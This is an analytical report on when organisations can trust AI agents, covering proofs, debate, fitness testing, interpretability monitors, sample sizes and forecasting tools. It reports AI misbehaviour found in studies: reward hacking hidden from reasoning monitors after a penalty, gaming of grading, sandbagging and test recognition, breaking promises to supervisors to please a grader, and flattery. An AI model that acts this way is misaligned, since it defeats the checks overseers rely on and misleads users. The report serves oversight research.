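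Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. If both figures are shares of the same set, about a third of the statements that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Rewarding an agent for finishing proofs can make this worse, because weakening the statement is often easier than fixing the bug. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise verification still takes, but their figures come from other researchers.

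A proof also can't protect against faults in parts of a system it doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it feed the program many malformed files.

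In 105 million runs, the verified code produced no memory errors, but Claude found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that opens archives, which crashed on a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on and which the proofs assume to be correct.

Nobody knows how to write "this agent will run the payroll honestly" as a formal statement, so a proof can't certify that an agent is fit for the job. A proof can still make fitness matter less by limiting the damage a bad agent could do, which lowers the loss L in the model of a delegation decision. For instance, a company could prove that the software around the agent never releases a payment above $10,000 without a human's key.

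### Checking answers by debate and critique

Most answers that people want from an AI come without a proof, so someone has to judge them, and the judge may know less than the AI. In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge only has to follow the argument, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

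In an early experiment with encouraging results, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

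*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the AI judge could see everything the debaters could. On these, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain therefore probably came from debaters pointing out useful passages. Real delegation may fall between the two settings, since a manager could read all 50,000 files an agent has changed but in practice won't.

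Debate has also helped people who already had strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about Covid by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges with assigned personalities and beliefs were more accurate than the people, scoring 78.5% compared with 70.1%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. The experiments covered ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each, and the judge chose between the statements before and after the debate. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the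 subject.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they still picked the false statement 42% of the time. With a single adviser, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Accuracy with debate rose to 65.3% when groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more. Confidence was generally informative, since judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgments were that confident. A company could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

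AI judges gave mixed results.

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma, a small open model, ended up slightly worse than a coin toss. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so this is a weak test of whether they could oversee an AI that knows far more than they do.

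Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This supports using models from several companies as judges, as with mediators.

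A simpler method is to have one AI criticize another's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on coding problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model attempted each problem, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Judges in the comparison group saw only the first model's defense of its own work. In three of five model pairings, the critic clearly improved the verdicts, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers (the false-pass rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points). In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

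The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critique seems to have replaced the judge's own checking. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a single independent critique gave almost the whole benefit with less computation.

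Elasky and colleagues suggest testing the critic and the judge on the intended kind of task before relying on them. This is good advice, but it requires tasks with known answers. They don't claim their results carry over to vaguer work such as planning research, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

A reviewer can also be highly accurate and still have a high false-pass rate, f. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 95% of the time but catches none of the mistakes, so f is 100%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI they knew to be mostly correct, and concludes that it is hard to give people in this position meaningful help.

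### Testing whether a system is fit for a role

A company could give its payroll agent last year's records, including 200 awkward cases, and count the mistakes. This capability test may be enough to rule an agent out, because an agent that fails can't do the job. Capability tests can also be reassuring when they show that a model can't cause some serious harm even with testers' help, because its intentions then hardly matter. But an agent capable enough for a demanding role can usually also do damage in it.

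Behavior tests check what a capable agent does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. For example, a company might plant an error that the agent could easily hide and see whether the agent reports it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

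A clean test result is hard to interpret, since the agent may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. A model may also deliberately do badly on a capability test and so look less dangerous than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers both possibilities in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. More realistic tests would help, but nobody can responsibly test an agent by giving it a real chance to do irreversible harm.

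Developers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) warns that reading this reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve, because more of their thinking never appears in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

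Interpretability researchers study the lists of numbers a model computes between the question and the answer, and some of their tools turn these numbers into words. For example, if someone asks a model which language people speak in the city with the Eiffel Tower, a tool might show "France" partway through the computation, before the model answers "French".

One such tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in the numbers at one stage inside a model would affect what comes later, and averages this over many pieces of text. The average gives researchers a fixed rule for translating that stage into words, but some measurements are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the internal states into groups and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's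 reasoning, though they present this as an early result.

Researchers can score a tool on the Eiffel Tower question because they know what the middle step should be. They rarely know whether a model is planning to deceive someone, so it is much harder to tell how often a tool would miss such a plan.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For now, the monitors are probably more useful for finding reasons to refuse a delegation than for justifying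 one, because people can investigate a sign of deception, but finding no sign may only mean that the tool missed it.

### A warning sign that faded

Developers often penalize reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. This discouraged the model from showing a warning sign.

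Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to leave more of its hacks unmentioned.

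A monitor that catches a hack only when the reasoning mentions it misses every silent hack, so its false-pass rate is the share of hacks that are silent. That share more than tripled. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 silent ones, there were about 126 at the end, including 46 silent ones.

The exact figures may not apply to larger runs, but it isn't surprising that penalizing a model for mentioning something teaches it not to mention it. The same could happen with any test that developers also use as a training signal. A monitor's false-pass rate measured before such training would be out of date afterward. Google could see the problem because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions. When a model hides something that leaves no trace in its work, there may be no second measure to compare with.

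### How many clean trials are enough

The false-pass rate is easiest to measure for answers, because researchers can show a judge wrong answers and count how many it approves. For proofs, the rate depends on whether the proof or its specification is being checked. A good checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but the AI judges of specifications missed a quarter of the faults. For fitness, researchers need systems they already know to be unfit, which often means making some unfit on purpose. They can then measure how often a test misses the planted faults, but the test may miss accidental faults more often.

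It also takes many trials to show that any failure rate is low. As in the Utah example, a system with a failure rate of p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent trials without a failure. The highest rate that a clean run doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an AI completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. If the AI in Utah treats 500 patients without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.6%. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

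The same rule applies to f, with each unfit system counting as one trial. The earlier model's limits on f for high stakes were about 4% and 0.4%, so a test would have to catch about 75 unfit systems in a row to show that it meets the first limit and about 750 to show that it meets the second. The systems would need to be unfit in different ways, because 75 versions of one planted fault are closer to one trial than to 75. Getting 750 realistic examples of AI systems that secretly undermine their owners seems very hard.

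Very large numbers of trials can mislead too. By the 3/n rule, 105 million clean runs of lean-zip would put the failure rate below about 1 in 35 million, but only for files like the ones Claude tried. An attacker deliberately searches for a file that fails, and needs only one. A proof is better for the property it covers because it rules out every exception, as long as its assumptions hold.

Trials can be used to predict an AI agent's behavior only if its future use resembles the trials. If the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, no number of clean tests can establish an upper limit on its failure rate in real use. Trials during real work avoid this problem, but they are slow. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would need more than eight years without a serious mistake to show a failure rate below one in a million, and the company using it would almost certainly have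 replaced the model by then.

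## Whether better tools lead to better decisions

A test that catches nearly every unfit system does no good if the board approves them anyway. In the model of early funding, u was the chance that a tool, once ready, governs the decision. The example used 0.3 for u, without evidence. Experiments on people who use AI advice give some idea of a realistic value, and so does the US government's attempt to get better forecasts into its intelligence reports.

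Following a tool only some of the time can reduce its value more than one might expect. The good tool from earlier passes 90% of fit systems and 10% of unfit ones, and is worth 0.61 to a cautious board. If the board ignores a random quarter of the passes and waits, its value falls to 0.46. If the board instead overrules a random quarter of the fails and delegates, the tool's value falls to 0.18, because the board approves about a third of the unfit systems (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%). A board that overrules more than about 36% of the fails would do better to wait every time.

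### People with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people working alone. But the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

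The results depended a lot on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that used equally accurate AI systems on two different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't. The hotel result is what we would see if people had followed the AI on a random 78% of reviews and their own guess on the rest. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI gained 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI alone, and lost 0.54 when the AI alone was better.

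A board that needs an epistemic tool is probably like the hotel-review readers, because it wants help with things it can't judge well itself. It will lose some of the tool's accuracy by second-guessing it. But if the board is going to make the decision either way, its performance with the tool should be compared with its performance alone. In that comparison, the gain was largest when the AI outperformed the people (0.74).

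Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. For example, a tool could estimate the chance of failure, and a board would decide only how much risk to accept. Only 3 of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from significant. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the AI systems tested are old. Newer ones may be better advisers, but they will also outperform the person more often, and second-guessing the AI does the most harm when the AI is better than the person.

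In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested how AI advice affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the methods of superforecasters. Others had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

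Average errors were 24% smaller than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one, and the difference between the two assistants was not significant. This is odd, because the biased assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the biased one overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the good one by 20%. A question about Bitcoin accounts for much of the similarity in results. Without that question, errors fell by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one, though the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data.

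People apparently filtered out some of the bad advice, or benefited just from talking the questions through. Either way, a group can improve after getting a tool without knowing whether the tool is sound. The participants didn't have to act on their forecasts, so the experiment measured their accuracy but not their decisions. Better information doesn't always help professionals. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2023 radiology study in which combining human judgment with AI didn't improve diagnosis.

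### Misjudging a delegation after making it

A randomized trial by METR suggests that even after people delegate work to AI, they can be wrong about whether it helped or hurt. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models of that period.

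The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off than the programmers, and predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and its tools are long out of date. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI doesn't help in other settings. The gap between what the programmers believed and the measured result is more relevant here. Each programmer had done about eight tasks with AI and eight without, and had reported the hours for each. A board that makes one large delegation and never sees what would have happened otherwise has much less to learn from.

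METR then tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools but had difficulty doing so. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten programmers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals still include a slowdown of up to 9%.

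Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, but considers the data very weak evidence of the true speed-up's size.

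*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large time saving. People may be better at picking which tasks to delegate than at judging how much they gain from delegating them.

People report much bigger gains when asked directly. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Looking back, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their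 work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the first trial was recording a slowdown among a different group of programmers.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. If so, showing people a measurement that contradicts the estimates of others like them may be an easy way to make their own estimates more realistic.

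In METR's latest design, every participant uses AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

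This avoids the problem of people refusing to work by hand, but because it compares two models, it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. A company that has relied on an AI agent for a year may also have nobody willing or able to work without it as a comparison group, so the best time to measure the value of delegating is probably before everyone depends on the agent.

### The forecasting tournaments after Iraq

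Before the 2003 war, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Afterward, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, set out to learn whether anyone could better predict uncertain events. According to Government Executive's *Predicting the Future May Be Easier Than You Think* (2016), five academic teams competed in a tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions.

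The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It trained people to start from base rates and watch for common biases, put them in teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure may overstate its skill, since someone who always bets against dramatic events is also right most of the time. Better evidence is that the project did 60% better than the average of untrained people working alone, and 40% better than the other teams.

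The agencies also had a prediction market on their classified network from 2010, where participants traded with points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts there.

Samotin and colleagues write that these forecasts were more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. In one comparison, five analysts who hadn't worked on the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel reanalyzed the data and found that the analysts' own individual forecasts had been as accurate as the market. Part of the market's lead may therefore have come from vague wording in the reports, and the agencies might have closed some of the gap just by writing "60%" instead of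 "likely".

Either way, the forecasts had almost no effect on what policymakers read. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in all the years it ran, or once for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the tournament's polling forecasts in a finished report, though the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material.

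The market also never had a permanent host agency. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it for a while and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mission. The funding ran out in 2020.

### Why the forecasts went unused

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programs, and sorted their answers into five possible obstacles.

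| Obstacle | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 2 |
| Not understanding how the forecasts came about | 2 |

One problem of bureaucratic politics was that no office was responsible for the forecasts. Another was fear, because the market gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's, and numerical forecasts leave a record of who was wrong. One former analyst had thought the participants were people in the agencies "who did not have an actual job".

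Most of the interviewees had ties to forecasting projects, and they were reporting impressions. Difficulty of use may also rank low because so few analysts tried the forecasts. Still, the general pattern is plausible, and it suggests that greater accuracy alone won't win a tool users. AI would remove only some of these obstacles. An AI forecaster can write out its reasons, which the market did not supply, and one interviewee said that readers struggled with bare probabilities. But it would still create a record that could embarrass a manager, and some office would still have to be responsible for the tool.

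Lack of interest in a forecast can also be reasonable. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. The board in the running example delegates only if the chance of fitness is above 95.2%, so a forecast that raises it from 20% to 40% can't change the board's decision, while one that raises it from 94% to 96% can. A tool that displayed the threshold next to the forecast would at least show users when the forecast could affect their decision.

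Many interviewees thought that one senior official asking to see the forecasts would do more to get them used than further evidence of their accuracy. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, but others feared that analysts would comply only as a formality. An AI company could limit such a rule to the riskiest case by requiring its board to give written reasons only when it overrules a failing result.

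### Answers to questions nobody asked

Michael Story, who used to work on the Good Judgment Project, suspects that explanations such as bureaucracy and ignorance are partly self-serving, because they let forecasters blame the customer (*Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*). Leaders keen on forecasting often ask Story for advice and are nearly always told not to set up a tournament.

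Story's main reason is that tournaments answer the wrong questions. Tournaments need players, who want clear questions with indisputable answers, such as whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. But a government wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. Tournaments also can't warn of a danger that nobody thought to write a question about, and they normally cost at least six figures.

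The British example comes from the pandemic, when politicians were privately telling people that the health minister was deluded to think a vaccine was imminent. A superforecaster Story knew was saying that it would arrive soon and that people should plan for it. Story says that forecasters were also ahead of official advice on masks and airborne transmission, but that most of their useful views appeared on Twitter, in private briefings and in group chats, not on the forecasting platforms. The tournaments had been good at finding these forecasters, but the forecasters were most useful when they chose the questions themselves.

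Forecasting questions about AI also often have no clear bearing on a decision. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* cites a tournament that asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. No pending decision obviously depends on the answer. CNAS (2017), a think tank, drew a similar lesson from a State Department bureau that used Good Judgment's tournaments, and advised forecasters to build their predictions into officials' decision-making process.

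Cheap AI forecasts made to order would meet several of these objections. Questions wouldn't have to be fun to attract forecasters. A manager could describe a real decision in the morning and have 50 conditional forecasts by lunch, without revealing a confidential plan to thousands of traders. Story's organization, the Swift Centre, already has skilled forecasters break one large topic into smaller questions and explain their thinking. AI could make that affordable for a decision as small as whether to let a payroll agent pay invoices without approval.

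An AI can also suggest dangers that the manager hasn't considered, though nobody should rely on it to find them all. But questions written for a particular decision are harder to score. "How worried should we be about this agent?" has no definite answer to check the tool's response against, unlike "Will the agent make a duplicate payment by March?" As a result, people may know less about the tool's accuracy on the questions that best fit the decision.

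### A rough range for u

None of these studies measures u directly, but they suggest how widely it can vary. Few senior people had asked for the intelligence market, and its u was probably a few percent at most. The hotel-review readers saw the AI's advice at the moment they chose, with no career at stake, and behaved as if u were nearly 0.8. For a company deciding how far to trust an AI system, u is probably between these values, perhaps 0.05 for a tool that outsiders built and sent to the board, and 0.5 for one that the company has written into its release procedure.

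With the earlier values of a (0.2) and V (0.61), this range gives a benefit between 0.006 and 0.061, a tenfold difference. Improving the tool matters less at these stakes, since even a false-pass rate of zero would raise V only from 0.61 to 0.81. A funder with a fairly good tool might therefore do more by getting one company to commit to using it than by paying for another round of improvements. This no longer holds when the possible losses are much larger, because a tool that wrongly passes 10% of unfit systems is then useless however faithfully people follow it.

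### A trial of delegation decisions

People with AI make more accurate forecasts and do better on many tasks, but none of the experiments above measured the quality of decisions about how much authority to give an AI system. The debate experiments come closest, but their judges only accepted or rejected single answers.

Researchers could test such decisions directly. They would build a set of payroll agents and plant faults in some of them. One might pay certain invoices twice, and another might hide its mistakes when nobody is checking. Teams of managers would then choose one of four levels of autonomy for each agent:

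1. The agent drafts payments, and a person approves each one.
2. The agent makes small payments by itself.
3. The agent makes all payments, and a person reviews them weekly.
4. The agent makes all payments without review.

The researchers would first run every agent at all four levels in a simulated company to find the highest level at which each one is safe. They would then give a randomly chosen half of the teams an epistemic tool. A delegation is wrong if a team gives a faulty agent more autonomy than is safe.

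Suppose teams without the tool make this mistake with 30% of the faulty agents, and the tool lowers it to 20%. The number of decisions needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. With 0.3 and 0.2, n is about 290.

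The real number would be somewhat larger, because decisions by the same team resemble each other. If each team judges five faulty agents and the correlation between its decisions is 0.1, the researchers need 1.4 times as many decisions, or about 82 teams per arm. With three people per team, two arms would need nearly 500 people.

The teams also need to judge some sound agents, because otherwise a tool that made them refuse every agent would look perfect. If half of the agents are faulty, the teams may become more suspicious than a real board would be. If only one in ten is faulty, as in the running example, the teams' behavior is more realistic, but the trial needs five times as many decisions to include the same number of faulty agents.

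A third arm could get reports that look convincing but belong to other agents. If those teams followed the reports just as readily, it would show that people trust the tool for reasons unrelated to its quality. The experiment with the biased forecasting assistant gives some reason to fear this. The researchers should also ask every team how much the tool helped and compare the answers with the scores, as METR did with its programmers. They should probably run the trial soon, while managers are still willing to be in the group without AI.

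### Catastrophes too rare for a trial

By the same formula, such a trial can't measure protection against rare disasters. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 decisions in each arm, and detecting a fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million would take about 47 million. Planting more faults solves this only if people respond to common, staged faults as they would to rare, real ones. And if an error could kill many people, researchers can't let it happen even once to compare the arms.

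Small trials can even make reckless teams look better than careful ones. Suppose reckless teams approve everything, and each approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Over 290 decisions, there is a 75% chance that no disaster happens. The reckless teams would then have completed more work than the careful ones, with no disasters on their record. Sempere makes a similar point about forecasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, forecasters who say "almost zero" will have the better record until one happens, which takes 50 years on average.

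Researchers can still test whether people respond properly to the stakes. They could give two groups of teams the same agents and tool, but tell one group that a failure would lose 20 times what a success would gain, and the other that it would lose 2,000 times as much. A pass from the good tool raises the chance that a system is fit to 98.8%. That is enough for the first group to delegate, since it needs 95.2%, but the second needs 99.95%. Any team in the second group that delegates because of a pass has made a mistake, and the researchers can count it without waiting for a failure.

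## Relying on AI advice as a form of delegation

A manager who grants a payroll agent autonomy whenever an AI tool approves it has also delegated part of that decision to the tool. This is an awkward objection to the whole strategy, because leaders who consult AI about whether to trust AI have already begun delegating to it before they decide.

A president could make every decision personally, but always from briefings written by an AI. In deciding whether to let AI systems run the country's cyber defenses, the president might read a briefing that describes three options and their risks but omits a fourth, a six-month trial at one agency. If the president thinks hard and picks one of the three, a human has formally made the decision, but the AI has settled much of the outcome by choosing what to mention. That is close to a decision handoff, and it is also a trust handoff if the AI could hide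 a serious danger without anyone finding out.

Presidents have always relied on staff, but staff errors can come to light because staff disagree with each other, leak and resign, and because journalists and rival agencies write their own accounts. Relying on AI advice is most harmful when the only way to discover an error in a briefing is to ask another AI with the same weakness.

The earlier model of a delegation decision gives a rough idea of how much shared weakness a board can tolerate. Its good tool wrongly passes 10% of unfit systems. Suppose that a share c of unfit systems have a fault to which the tool is completely blind, perhaps because developers trained both in the same way. The false-pass rate is then

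f = c + 0.1(1 − c),

which passes the limit of 0.405 once c is above about 34%. From there on, the board would do better to ignore the tool and wait.

### Epistemic misalignment

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* names epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers its users' beliefs away from the truth without their noticing, as one of the two biggest risks of rapid progress in these tools. To improve a tool, developers need some way to tell which answers are good. They can check forecasts against what happens, but they have no such check for a question like "Is this AI wise enough to set our research priorities?", so they have to use ratings from people or from other AIs. If people rate satisfying arguments above correct ones, training makes the tool better at producing satisfying arguments, and its users are unlikely to notice because they tend to share the raters' preferences.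 Using AIs as raters doesn't solve this, because small errors in one AI may grow as it helps train the next.

Relying on AI advice could go badly even if the AI doesn't seek power. Forethought gives the example of whether digital minds are conscious. People who rely on subtly bad advice about this might give the universe to minds that feel nothing, or mistreat minds that do feel.

Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model to follow its grader. A model that does what its grader rewards behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore set the grader's preferences against the developers'. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the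 grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by using a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
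|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. The evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main tests. The run had no safety training, and o3 is an old model, so the results are weak evidence about the advisers people use now. Still, an adviser with this tendency would do well on every question its developers can grade but might go wrong on the others, and its users would see only the excellent record.

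### Unwelcome advice and flattery

As noted earlier, AI companies have a reason to train their models to voice fewer concerns about AI development. They might also do so by accident, if raters find warnings preachy and mark them down. Training can remove a warning without removing the problem. In the Google training run described earlier, a penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less, even as signs of them in its work increased.

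Suppose such training makes the good tool more lenient toward all systems, so that it passes 98% of fit ones instead of 90%, and 40% of unfit ones instead of 10%. Users would notice fewer false alarms and might well be pleased, but the tool's value to a cautious board would fall from 0.61 to 0.08.

Flattery is better documented. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In one experiment, described in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a non-flattering version, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They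 also rated the AI's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

These were private quarrels, and a board with lawyers in the room may be harder to flatter. But the ratings are worrying for anyone choosing an adviser. A board that tries two advisers and keeps the one that seems better may keep the one that flatters it, and a developer that trains on user ratings will tend to produce more advisers that flatter.

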